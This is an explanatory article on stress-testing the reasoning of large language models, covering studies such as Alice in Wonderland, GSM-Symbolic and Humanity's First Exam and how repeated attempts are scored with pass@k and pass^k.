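# Stress-testing the reasoning of large language models

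## What a reasoning stress test is

A reasoning stress test is a set of problems built to find the conditions under which a large language model's reasoning fails. Most of the problems are easy for a person. Researchers change one thing at a time, such as a name, a number, the order of two sentences, or the length of the task, and record where the model's answers go wrong. The term comes from engineering, where a stress test pushes a system past its normal load to find its weak points.

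The models of late 2026 prove theorems that defeated mathematicians for generations, yet they still sometimes get easy problems wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of elementary questions, lists among recent results verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem of fluid flow and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. One of the benchmark's questions shows a picture of some coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several companies get it wrong at least some of the time. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 also says that general-purpose models can excel in complex settings and still fail at counting objects.

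Researchers call a model's abilities "jagged" when it can do some very hard tasks but fails at some trivial ones. Kelly and colleagues trace the phrase "jagged frontier", meaning the uneven boundary of what a model can do, to a 2023 paper by Dell'Acqua and colleagues and to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

### How a language model produces an answer

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Before text reaches the network, a program splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After repeating this an enormous number of times, developers usually train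 the model further on examples of good answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can check.

The model is autoregressive, which means it answers a question by predicting one token, adding it to the text, and predicting the next from the longer text. It has two sources of information: its parameters, which stay fixed once training ends, and the text so far, which includes the user's prompt and the model's own output. For example, the capital of Peru is stored in the parameters, while the terms of a contract the user has pasted in are in the prompt. The model can fail to retrieve the capital or misread the contract, and a good test distinguishes these errors.

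Tokenization alone explains some well-known errors. A model may receive "strawberry" as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters, and so miscount them. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares this to a limit of perception and warns against drawing strong conclusions about a model's cognitive capacities from such errors.

Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning, usually called thinking or chain of thought, before they give a final answer. This helps because each token the model writes becomes input for the next, so the model can use partial results later. Without thinking, the model has to do the work inside the network, which is called latent reasoning. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) cites theoretical results that transformers, the network design behind most of these models, cannot solve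 many step-by-step problems in a single pass. A test result therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the model could think first.

Some people object to calling what language models do reasoning. Federico Nanni, a data scientist at the Alan Turing Institute, describes it in Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'* as "next‑token prediction dressed up as a chain of thought". Researchers can run a stress test without settling that argument, because the test measures whether a model still answers correctly when the problem changes.

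A very small model makes it easiest to see how prediction can produce jaggedness. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained one from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Its vocabulary had 17 tokens: the fifteen tiles, the empty square and a full stop for "solved". It trained on a million solutions by a "teacher" algorithm, each starting from a random board. On 3,000 new boards, the model reproduced the teacher's exact moves 2,996 times and solved two of the other four another way.

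Then Bhatia gave the model a board one move from completion. It made a few wrong moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already solved. The model was confident in its first wrong moves, giving them a probability of over 97 percent. The training data explains these failures. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random starting boards will most likely include none. The boards easiest for a six-year-old were therefore the least familiar to the model. Commercial models learn from far more varied text and will rarely have such a clear gap in their training, but the experiment shows that problems that are easier for people are not necessarily easier for a model.

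### How it differs from a benchmark

An ordinary benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and its main result is the percentage of right answers. That percentage is useful for ranking models but much less useful for finding out what is wrong with one. Suppose two models each answer 950 of 1,000 word problems correctly. The first model's 50 errors are scattered across different kinds of problems, while the second model's 50 errors all come from problems that mention a number the solution does not need. Both score 95%, but anyone who knew about the second model's weakness could trigger it at will.

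Researchers' habits make this worse. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which scores climb to 90 or 95%, researchers attribute the remaining errors to mistakes in the answer key, and everyone moves on to a harder benchmark without examining those errors closely. Vendrow and colleagues examined them and found real patterns. When asked which of two events came second, several models from early 2025 named the first one more than 85% of the time.

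A stress test is an attempt to find cases where a model does not behave as expected. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls the expectation a "contract", an explicit statement of what the system should do that specially designed inputs can prove false. One reasonable contract is that a model's judgement about a set of facts should not depend on the choice of a word in the question.

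*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) includes this example of a stress test. Person A spends three, two and four hours on home maintenance, and Person B spends five, one and three. Does B spend more time than A? Both totals are nine hours, so the answer is no, and it is still no if "less" replaces "more" in the question. Models leaned towards "more" when the question said "more" and towards "less" when it said "less".

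The second question is a variant, a copy of a problem with one change whose effect the tester can measure. A careful tester would also add a control problem, a near-copy that needs only one of the original's steps. Here, it could ask for just B's total. If the model answers nine, bad addition is not the cause.

Testers choose stress-test problems that they expect models to get wrong, so a 30% failure rate does not estimate how often ordinary users will meet the fault. Benchmarks mostly avoid this limitation. The stress-test result shows that the fault exists and roughly what triggers it.

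The method is older than today's models. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) tested systems that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Adding the uninformative phrase "and false is not true" cut the best system's accuracy from 74% to about 40%, when guessing would give 33%. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) credits them with introducing the term "stress test" to this field. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted behavioural testing from software engineering, using templates to generate simple test cases. They found that a commercial program for judging the mood of a text failed 76% of the basic negation tests.

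### The kinds of failure

By 2026 there were enough separate findings to need classifying. Song and colleagues define a reasoning failure as a response that departs significantly from the expected logical coherence, relevance or factual correctness, and they divide these failures into three types.

Fundamental failures occur across many kinds of task, and the survey attributes them to how the models are built and trained. One example comes from a memory exercise used in psychology. The model sees the letters Z, X, Z, Q, X one at a time and must mark any letter that matches the one two places back. The correct answer is the third letter, but models marked the fourth.

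Some limits are narrower and appear in particular domains, such as social reasoning or physics, where people would expect a model to cope but it fails. In one story, Mary picks up a can of mouldy crisps in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Models correctly answered that Mary does not know about the mould, but when asked what she would do next, they often predicted that she would report it.

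Failures of robustness are different because the model may get the original problem right but change its answer when someone reorders the options in a multiple-choice question or renames a variable in code, even though the task is the same. Ordinary benchmarks are especially bad at detecting this because they normally include each question in only one form.

Song and colleagues also classify each failure by the kind of reasoning involved: informal judgement, formal logic and mathematics, or "embodied" reasoning about the physical world. This classification is useful, though its categories overlap. For example, the survey classes cognitive biases, such as being swayed by the word "more", as fundamental in origin and also as robustness problems in their effects. A tester can observe a robustness problem directly, but calling it "fundamental" also implies that the architecture causes it, which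 wrong answers alone cannot establish. It is safer to read "fundamental" as "widespread" until there is evidence from inside the model.

Many of the survey's examples are also old. In one, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to notice that the rule for sorting cards had changed, and it scored 25.1%. Results like that are better evidence of which kinds of failure to look for than of how often current models fail.

### Three explanations of a wrong answer

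When a model gets a simple question wrong, it may lack the ability to answer it, it may have the ability but fail to apply it, or the test may be faulty. Much of the argument over stress tests is about which of these happened in a given case.

The test itself is the first thing to check, because faulty tests are common. Vendrow and colleagues took questions from fifteen popular benchmarks and manually inspected every one that at least one leading model got wrong. About 5% of GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school mathematics problems, was flawed. One problem starts with ten stalls of cows and then divides new cows among "the twenty stalls". In a problem from another set, you have 14 bags of cookies and are asked how many bags you have, but the answer is given as 2. On most of the fifteen benchmarks, such errors caused more than half of the models' apparent failures. The true number of flawed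 questions may be higher, because the method misses any on which every model matched the answer key.

Expert-level tests have the same problem. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark that covers many disciplines. Sixteen of the reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible.

Cleaning up the questions does not eliminate the failures, however. One of the remaining failures is on a question about somebody who has no spoon, stirs their coffee with a pen, and regrets it because "it got full of ink". Most of the models that Vendrow and colleagues tested failed to identify "it" as the coffee.

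The remaining, harder question is whether the model lacks an ability or has it but did not use it. Millière and Rathkopf address this with a distinction from linguistics between competence and performance. Competence is a system's capacity to meet some standard under ideal conditions, and performance is how closely its behaviour meets that standard on a given occasion. For example, a student who gets a sum wrong in their head and then right on paper had the competence the first time but performed poorly.

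A language model's results can also depend on how it is tested. Researchers can ask a model whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is the better sentence, or they can compare the probabilities it assigns to the two. Hu and Frank, whose experiment Millière and Rathkopf describe, found that comparing probabilities often gives better results. In those cases the model already assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, but asking for an explicit judgement makes it less likely to choose that sentence.

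The amount of computation a model uses also affects its answer. The experimental model Huginn can repeat its internal processing a variable number of times before it answers. One test sentence describes someone putting glow sticks into jars and having to buy larger jars because the blank "were too big". After a few repetitions the model prefers "jars" for the blank, but with more it settles on "glow sticks". The model and the sentence stay the same throughout, so the early error cannot mean that the model lacked the ability.

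Other cases are much less clear. Webb and colleagues reported that language models match or beat average human performance on analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell repeated the exercise with a scrambled alphabet, saw performance fall, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a scrambled alphabet forces the model to count positions, which models do badly unless they can run code. Millière and Rathkopf find this reply plausible. On this account the fault is in counting rather than analogy, but a user who needed the right letter would still not have it. Whether the model lacks the ability therefore depends on which ability one means.

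People who defend a model this way can always think of an excuse for its failure. *Deflating Deflationism* sensibly allows one to keep crediting a model with an ability after a failure only if something else explains the failure better than the lack of that ability. Removing the suspected obstacle and testing again can show whether it caused the failure. If the model recovers once it can run code, think for longer or answer in another format, the obstacle was real. If it passes the control problems but keeps failing despite rewording, repeated attempts and extra thinking, a missing ability becomes the best explanation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a single trial can neither establish a capacity nor rule it out.

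Even then, the answer may depend on how one describes the task. Bhatia's puzzle model loses when it starts one move from the end, but it makes the right last move in every game it wins. It can finish a puzzle if it has played the earlier moves itself.

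## Changing a problem without changing its difficulty

When a model solves a word problem, it may have learned a method that works for every problem of that kind, or it may have seen that particular problem in training. A tester can find out which by changing the problem's details and asking again. If the new problem is no harder and the model gets it wrong, its earlier correct answer depended on something besides the method. Most of the tester's work is making sure that the new problem is no harder.

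### Turning a problem into a template

In one problem from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys. The tube held 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14 balls. To turn this problem into a template, a tester replaces the total with t and the other three numbers with x, y and z, so the answer becomes t − x − y − z. Names and objects can become variables too. The tester then gives each variable a range and adds conditions that exclude absurd cases, such as a negative number of balls or, in problems with division, half a person. A program can then pick values, fill in the text and calculate the correct answer as many times as needed.

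In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made 100 templates like this. Their software checked that no original values remained in the template and that putting them back gave the original answer. They also read ten random samples from each template and, after testing the models, rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

These checks catch wrong answer keys, but a variant with a correct answer can still be a bad variant. A valid one meets these conditions:

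- It needs the same steps as the original, in the same order.
- Each step is as easy as before. Adding 160 to 245 takes the same method as adding 3 to 4, but models make more mistakes on it.
- It differs from the original in one respect, so that a change in the score has only one possible cause.
- Its wording has one reasonable answer, even for a reader who doesn't know what the tester has in mind.
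- The template that produced it can also produce the original. If the ranges exclude the original numbers, the tester is comparing two different sorts of problem.

The two best-known studies of this kind each violate at least one of these conditions, and much of the argument about them is over how much that matters.

### The Alice in Wonderland problem

*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) used a much shorter problem. It begins "Alice has N brothers and she also has M sisters" and asks how many sisters Alice's brother has. His sisters are Alice and her M sisters, so the answer is M + 1, though M is a tempting wrong answer. The number of brothers makes no difference.

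They used four variations, with no number above seven:

| Variation | What Alice has, in the order given | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 brothers, 6 sisters | 7 |
| 2 | 2 sisters, 4 brothers | 3 |
| 3 | 4 sisters, 1 brother | 5 |
| 4 | 4 brothers, 1 sister | 2 |

Each variation came with one of three prompts. The standard prompt asked for a solution and a final answer in a fixed format. The thinking prompt also told the model to think carefully and check its work, and the restricted prompt allowed only the answer. In 60 trials per variation, GPT-4 was right nearly every time on variation 4 and wrong nearly every time on variation 3, with all three prompts.

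An average hides how much a model's accuracy differs between variations. With prompts that allowed written reasoning, GPT-4 averaged 48% over the four variations, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4o 59%. Someone who saw only the 48% would think GPT-4 gets each variation right about half the time.

Luck cannot explain the swing. If a model is right with probability p, the standard error of its score over n trials is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is at most 6.5 percentage points for 60 trials. The sampling settings may have exaggerated the swing, though. The researchers used a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model choose its most probable token more often. At that temperature, a 55 to 45 preference between two tokens becomes about 88 to 12. In the later version of the study, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) report that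 the main pattern held under other settings.

A more serious problem is that the variations differ in word order as well as in their numbers. Variations 1 and 4 mention the brothers first, while 2 and 3 mention the sisters first. GPT-4's best and worst results come from variations that differ in both ways, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered, and the cause of the fault is less certain than the phrase "only the numbers changed" suggests. The fault is real either way, because neither difference would affect a reader who understood the problem.

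### What the control problems rule out

To rule out simpler weaknesses, such as misreading numbers or not knowing how families work, the researchers wrote three control problems, which keep the opening sentence and change the question:

- **How many brothers does Alice's sister have?** The answer is N, which the model can copy from the prompt. A model that gets this right can read the numbers and work out that sisters share their brothers.
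- **How many siblings does Alice have?** The answer is N + M. Success here rules out trouble with choosing and carrying out an addition.
- **How many girls are there in total?** The answer is M + 1, just as in the original. The model has to notice from the word "she" that Alice is a girl and then count her, so a right answer rules out the possibility that it overlooked her sex or left her out of the total.

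The researchers chose the numbers so that the correct answers were again 7, 3, 5 and 2, and ran 60 trials of each variation. Models that had scored close to zero on the original did well on all three controls, and the large swings mostly disappeared. The girls question is the most informative of the three because it needs the same sum as the original. It leaves out the step of looking at the family from the brother's side and counting Alice among his sisters, so the error most likely occurs there.

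This conclusion does not necessarily hold for other models. NuminaMath-7B, which won an AI competition on olympiad mathematics in July 2024, scored close to zero on the Alice problem and much better on the controls. But its score on the girls question still swung from one variation to the next, so trouble with counting Alice remains a possible cause of its low score on the Alice problem.

The expected answer assumes that all the children share both parents, and some readers object that Alice's brother might be a half-brother with other sisters. But this ambiguity is the same in all four variations, so it cannot explain why GPT-4 solved one and failed another. The researchers also wrote a version about friends, which states that everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else and has no other friends. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus still showed large swings on it.

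### Why majority voting does not help

A common remedy for unreliable answers is to ask the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. This works when the right answer is the most likely one. Suppose a model chooses between one right and one wrong answer, and is right 60% of the time. A vote over 25 attempts will be right about 85% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same vote will be right about 15% of the time, which is worse than asking once.

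On variation 3, where Alice has four sisters and the correct answer is 5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus most often answered 4. Majority voting would have returned 4 and made the error more consistent. On variation 4 the same models most often gave the correct answer, 2, so voting would have helped on a problem they already handled better. A user with a single question can't tell whether voting will help or reinforce an error. Measures such as pass^k, which count a model as successful only if all k attempts are right, record the unreliability that voting hides.

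### Leaked problems and reasoning models

Once a template is public, later models may train on it. The Alice problem came out in May 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed in June. The model scored close to 100% on all four variations and on a copy with Bob in place of Alice. It did badly on an unpublished version: Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has three sisters, and Bob has six brothers. How many brothers does Alice have? The answer is seven, which is Bob plus his six brothers.

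To test whether leaked data could produce this pattern, Nezhurina and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples from the original template. Its score on the original rose from near zero to near 100% on most variations. It also did well on the copy with Bob, but still did poorly on the version with both children. Leakage could therefore explain Claude's results, but the experiment doesn't show that it does, and a month is not much time for a new problem to enter a model's training data.

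For that reason, the researchers used less familiar versions to test reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. These models did much better than conventional ones. On average across the friends problem and two harder related problems, the larger reasoning models mostly scored between 30% and 60%, while the largest conventional models scored well below 20%. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70%.

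The swings persisted, however. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 59% on the friends problem, with large differences between variations. One 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 94% on MATH-500 and 0.3% on the friends problem. A similar model of the same size scored 70% on the friends problem, so one would want to read the raw answers before drawing any conclusion from the 0.3%.

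One of the harder problems also removes the doubt about word order, because only one number, M, changes between its variations. Alice has three male colleagues and M female ones, all colleagues of one another. Bob has his own circle, with two female colleagues and one male. Matilda is the only person who belongs to both circles, and the question is how many female colleagues she has. She has Alice and the other M − 1 women in Alice's circle, and one more woman in Bob's, so the answer is again M + 1. With M = 1, o3-mini was right more than 90% of the time, but with M = 6 it was right less than 10% of the time. The stronger o1-preview fell from above 80% to below 60%.

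This is better evidence of sensitivity to numbers than the original problem gave. But the variation may be easier when M is 1, because Matilda must then be Alice's only female colleague and there are no other women in that circle to count. GPT-4's best result on the original problem also came with M = 1.

The 2026 version of the study also tested only older models, all from 2025 or earlier. Its scores show that learning to write out long thinking raised these models' average but did not make them reliable on every variation. Finding out how often a model from late 2026 would fail requires a separate test, which should use new templates because the existing ones have been public for so long.

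### GSM-Symbolic and the argument over its numbers

The Alice study examines a few problems very closely, while GSM-Symbolic examines many in less depth. Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 questions from each of 100 templates and gave all 5,000 to 25 models. They divided the questions into 50 sets of 100, each containing one variant of every original problem. Each prompt included eight worked examples.

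GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the 100 original questions and averaged 94.9% on the variants. Scores fell more for smaller models, from 87.0% to 79.1% for Gemma2-9B and from 88.0% to 82.1% for Phi-3.5-mini. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. The researchers took the declines as a sign that the original questions had leaked into the training data, and they suggested that models imitate solution steps they have seen instead of reasoning. They wrote that every model did worse on the variants, but in their table o1-mini rose from 93.0% to 94.5%.

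They also emphasized how much a model's score varied between the 50 sets. The gap between the best and worst sets was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov responded in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) by calculating how much variation to expect from chance. If a model has a probability p of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions will have a standard deviation of √(100p(1 − p)). For Gemma2-9B that is about 4 points, which would produce a gap of roughly 18 points over 50 sets, so the observed gap was, if anything, smaller than expected.

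In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that this treats a model's answers like tosses of a weighted coin, whereas someone who understands a problem should get it right every time. The variants that change only the names have identical arithmetic, so a model that solved the original should solve them all, and Gemma2-9B did not. Their reply has merit because in most of their tests the model always chose the most probable token. Repeating the same prompt therefore gives the same answer, so any change in the answer was caused by the new name. A model that can solve a problem about one person but not the same problem about another has a fault, even though the total spread is unremarkable.

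The evidence for a decline in the average is weaker. The ICLR Blogposts analysis tested each model separately and found no statistically significant difference for 21 of the 25. Three did significantly worse on the variants and one did significantly better. Two of these four results appear to depend on a copying error in the original table. For both Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b, the table lists identical variant scores, down to the standard deviation, for the base and instruction-tuned versions, although the two versions differ on the original questions by 17 and 13 points respectively.

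A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. With only 100 original questions, even Gemma2-9B's eight-point fall was not significant. When the same analysis combined seven largely independent models, it found weak evidence that models do worse on the variants.

The variants may also have been harder than the original problems. In the toy problem, the published template draws the total from between 100 and 500 and the number of balls from between 85 and 200. The original total was 62, with 14 balls, so the template cannot produce the problem it came from. The analysis in ICLR Blogposts estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums right 82.1% of the time with the published ranges and 86.6% of the time with ranges that fit the original. This 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points that the model lost overall, though it comes from a single template. For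 Llama3-8b, the difference was only 0.8 points.

Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the arithmetic in Gemma2-9B's written solutions and found it correct in 98.9% of equations on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. Over a solution with four equations, that difference would lower accuracy by about two percentage points, much less than the eight-point drop in the model's score. Larger numbers therefore seem to explain much of the decline for some models but little of it for others.

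Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, settled most of this by rerunning 20 of the open models. Their statistical model gives each template its own level of difficulty, so it does not count 50 variants of one problem as 50 independent pieces of evidence. They found a significant effect for 8 of the 20 models. They also confirmed that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals.

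To measure the size of the numbers, they added the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in a question. The total is about 5.1 for the original toy problem, with 31, 8, 9 and 62, and about 7.8 for a variant with 60, 45, 70 and 300. Once they took this into account, the effect was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

The same researchers then varied the format of the worked examples to look for causes. Phi-2 stopped losing points when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that its own arithmetic is weak. Gemma-2b recovered when the examples began by listing the given quantities, so it may have had trouble keeping track of what each number referred to. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which they found no better explanation than patterns learned in training. The researchers acknowledge that these explanations are guesses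 from behaviour, and all the models are small and old. Still, the rerun's results are enough to reject the claim that language models in general were only matching patterns.

### The irrelevant clause

Sampling noise cannot explain GSM-Symbolic's best-known result. Mirzadeh and colleagues added to each problem a statement that sounds relevant but should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

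On these questions GPT-4o scored 63.1%, o1-preview 77.4% and Phi-3-mini 18.0%. The analysis in ICLR Blogposts found that every model scored significantly lower than on the original questions. Some models did no better after seeing eight solved variants of the same problem without the extra clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues saw this as evidence of a deep flaw in reasoning, but it is hard to reconcile with their theory, because a model that merely matched patterns could have copied the eight solutions.

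The models may instead have taken the clause as a hint. People usually have a reason for mentioning that five kiwis are small, so a reader could suppose that the small ones don't count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests this explanation on Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the version of GPT-4o current in 2024. Apple never released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for the rerun. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and kept only 117 of the 945 usable questions.

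When all the clauses were included, scores fell about as much as in the original study. With only the 117 approved clauses, they fell by zero to two points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no fall. The 2024 model recovered along with the newer ones, so the difference came from the choice of clauses and not from progress in the models.

The filter may have removed some unambiguous clauses too. It kept a 15% discount for people who buy at least 50 anchors, in a problem where the customer buys fewer. But it removed a remark that an item had been on sale for €12 last month, on the grounds that either price might be valid, though most people would ignore last month's price. It would probably also have rejected one of Mirzadeh and colleagues' clearest examples, in which Liam buys school supplies and the question asks what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year.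 The word "now" makes it clear that he should pay the current price of $291, but o1-preview applied last year's prices and answered $261.90.

A language model that decides which clauses could mislead a reasonable solver may discard the ones that mislead language models. Opus and GPT-5.5 agreed only modestly as auditors, with one keeping 36% of the questions and the other 12%. The scores held up under either auditor, which is reassuring, but neither can replace human readers. A panel of people who solved each question without knowing its purpose could show which clauses are ambiguous, and the models' errors on the remaining questions would then be errors of reasoning.

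## Scoring whether a model is right every time

A model can answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when asked again in the same words. Models usually pick each token partly at random, in proportion to the probabilities the network assigns, so two runs can diverge early and reach different answers. A tester therefore asks each question several times and has to decide how to combine the results. The five best models on a benchmark of elementary questions score 100% by one method and average 85.8% by another.

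### Three ways to score repeated attempts

Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is right, averaged over all the questions. It is what most people mean by accuracy. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k are right.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and its attempts are independent. The chance that all k attempts are right, pass^k, is p^k. The chance that all k are wrong is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one is right, pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 0.8 and k is 4, pass@4 is 99.8% and pass^4 is 41%. More attempts raise pass@k and lower pass^k, unless the model is always right or always wrong.

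Which score to use depends on what happens to the wrong answers. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) traces pass@k to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues. That measure suits writing code, because automatic tests can identify a working program and the programmer can discard the rest. It is less suitable when a wrong answer is an action that can't be discarded, such as cancelling a customer's flight without being asked. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for this kind of work. It tested agents, which are models that can take actions through software tools, on customer-service requests. A second language model played the customer, and a program compared the final state of the shop's or airline's database with the correct one. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

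A high pass@k can also come from guessing. A model that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions has a pass@4 of 94%, and with three plausible answers per question its pass@4 is still 80%. So getting a question right once in several tries is weak evidence of ability when there are few answers to choose from.

In practice the tester doesn't know p and has only a record of n attempts, of which c were right. The obvious estimate of pass^k is (c/n)^k, but on average it comes out too high. Yao and colleagues instead count the possible groups of k attempts and work out what share of them contain no failure:

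pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Say a model gets five of six attempts right and k is 4. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six attempts, and five of those contain only correct attempts, so the estimate is 5/15, or 33%. The obvious method, (5/6)⁴, would have given 48%. The matching estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), which here is 100% because only one attempt failed, so any group of four includes a correct one.

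Both formulas assume that each attempt starts from the same position. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this holds only if earlier attempts don't change the outside world for later ones. For example, if an agent refunds a customer on its first attempt, the second attempt is a different task.

### Two models that average 90%

Suppose Model A has a 0.9 chance of getting each question right, while Model B always solves the same 90% of questions and never solves the rest.

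| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 90% | 90% |
| pass@4 | 99.99% | 90% |
| pass^4 | 65.6% | 90% |

Model A's pass^4 is 0.9^4, or 65.6%, on every question. Model B's pass^4 is 90%, the same as its average, because its p on each question is either 1 or 0, and raising those to the fourth power doesn't change them. These are the lowest and highest pass^4 scores possible for a model that averages 90%, so pass^4 can't be worked out from the average alone.

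The two patterns suggest different causes. Model A can evidently solve every question, so its errors come from something going wrong in particular runs, such as an unlucky token choice or a skipped line of working. Extra attempts therefore help, and a majority vote over three answers will be right 97% of the time.

Extra attempts don't help Model B. It may lack an ability the tenth question needs, or it may misread that question the same way every time. The answer key may also be wrong. Vendrow and colleagues found this to be common, so when a strong model fails a question on every attempt, rereading the question is a good first step.

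Under settings that make a model always choose its most probable token, even Model A will look like Model B. Testers should therefore repeat questions under the settings that users will have.

Treating variations of a question as separate questions can reveal that seemingly random failures are systematic. GPT-4's 48% average on the Alice in Wonderland problem looks like a coin toss until one separates the variations. Kim, Gu and colleagues saw something similar in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, where they gave three capable models, including gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, school maths problems generated from templates. On some templates, the failures were systematic. A fault that seems random may therefore have a trigger the tester hasn't found yet, so it is worth sorting failures by the numbers, names and wording of the question before attributing them to chance.

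Real models fall between A and B, and two of them can differ much more in how many tasks they get right every time than in their average scores. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or refunding part of an order, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.5% and Kimi-K3 averaged 57.4%, but Opus completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times, while Kimi completed 17.6%.

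By simple division, about 71% of Opus's successes were on tasks that it completed every time, compared with 31% of Kimi's. Opus is closer to Model B, because a manager could find out which tasks it handles and give it those. Most of Kimi's successes were on tasks that it also failed at least once, so one couldn't count on it to complete them on any given day. The two models are only nine points apart in average accuracy but 30 points apart in tasks completed every time.

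### Humanity's First Exam

The benchmark with the 100% and 85.8% scores is Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released on November 24, 2026. It has 544 prompts covering 20 elementary skills, and 316 of them include an image. Kelly and colleagues wanted to measure how consistently a model gets easy tasks right, which they call the reliability floor, rather than the hardest task it can solve. They therefore combined repeated attempts with variants. The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with an original "seed" question and three variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

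Kelly and colleagues began with widely shared social-media posts about silly mistakes by new models. They put together 500 trial prompts from these posts, public lists of failures and elementary-level reasoning exams. Many of the prompts turned out to need several skills at once, which makes a wrong answer hard to interpret, so the researchers divided the skills more finely, into 23. They then wrote new seed questions that had not appeared online. Each seed had to meet these requirements:

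- It tests a single skill.
- At least one of five models gets it wrong at least once in four attempts. The panel consisted of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and two versions of Gemini 3.1 (Pro and the smaller Flash-Lite), and the researchers ran this check in May and June 2026.
- Reviewers agree that it is easy to explain, that people can solve it without special knowledge, and that a leading model's failure on it would look absurd. The researchers call this last quality "Shock Value".

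This left 321 seeds, more than twice as many as the finished benchmark uses. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered every seed in the final set correctly.

The main score, family pass^4, is strict. According to Faisal, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, or 16 right answers in all. The researchers ran each prompt six times, without web search or code execution. If one applies the counting formula to each prompt and multiplies the four results, a single wrong answer among a family's 24 lowers the family's score from 1 to 1/3.

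Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five had a pass@1 between 96% and 98%, and all scored 100% on family pass@4, which credits a model for solving a family at least once. On the stricter main score, family pass^4, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's own flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 fell outside the top five with 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

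Some of the drop is expected, because getting 16 answers right is harder than getting one right. Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts. If every answer had that same chance of being right, Astra would get all 16 right in 0.978^16, or 70%, of the families. It did so in 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in a small number of families, equivalent to about ten of the 136. There was no family it could never solve, so Astra is inconsistent on these few families rather than unable to solve them.

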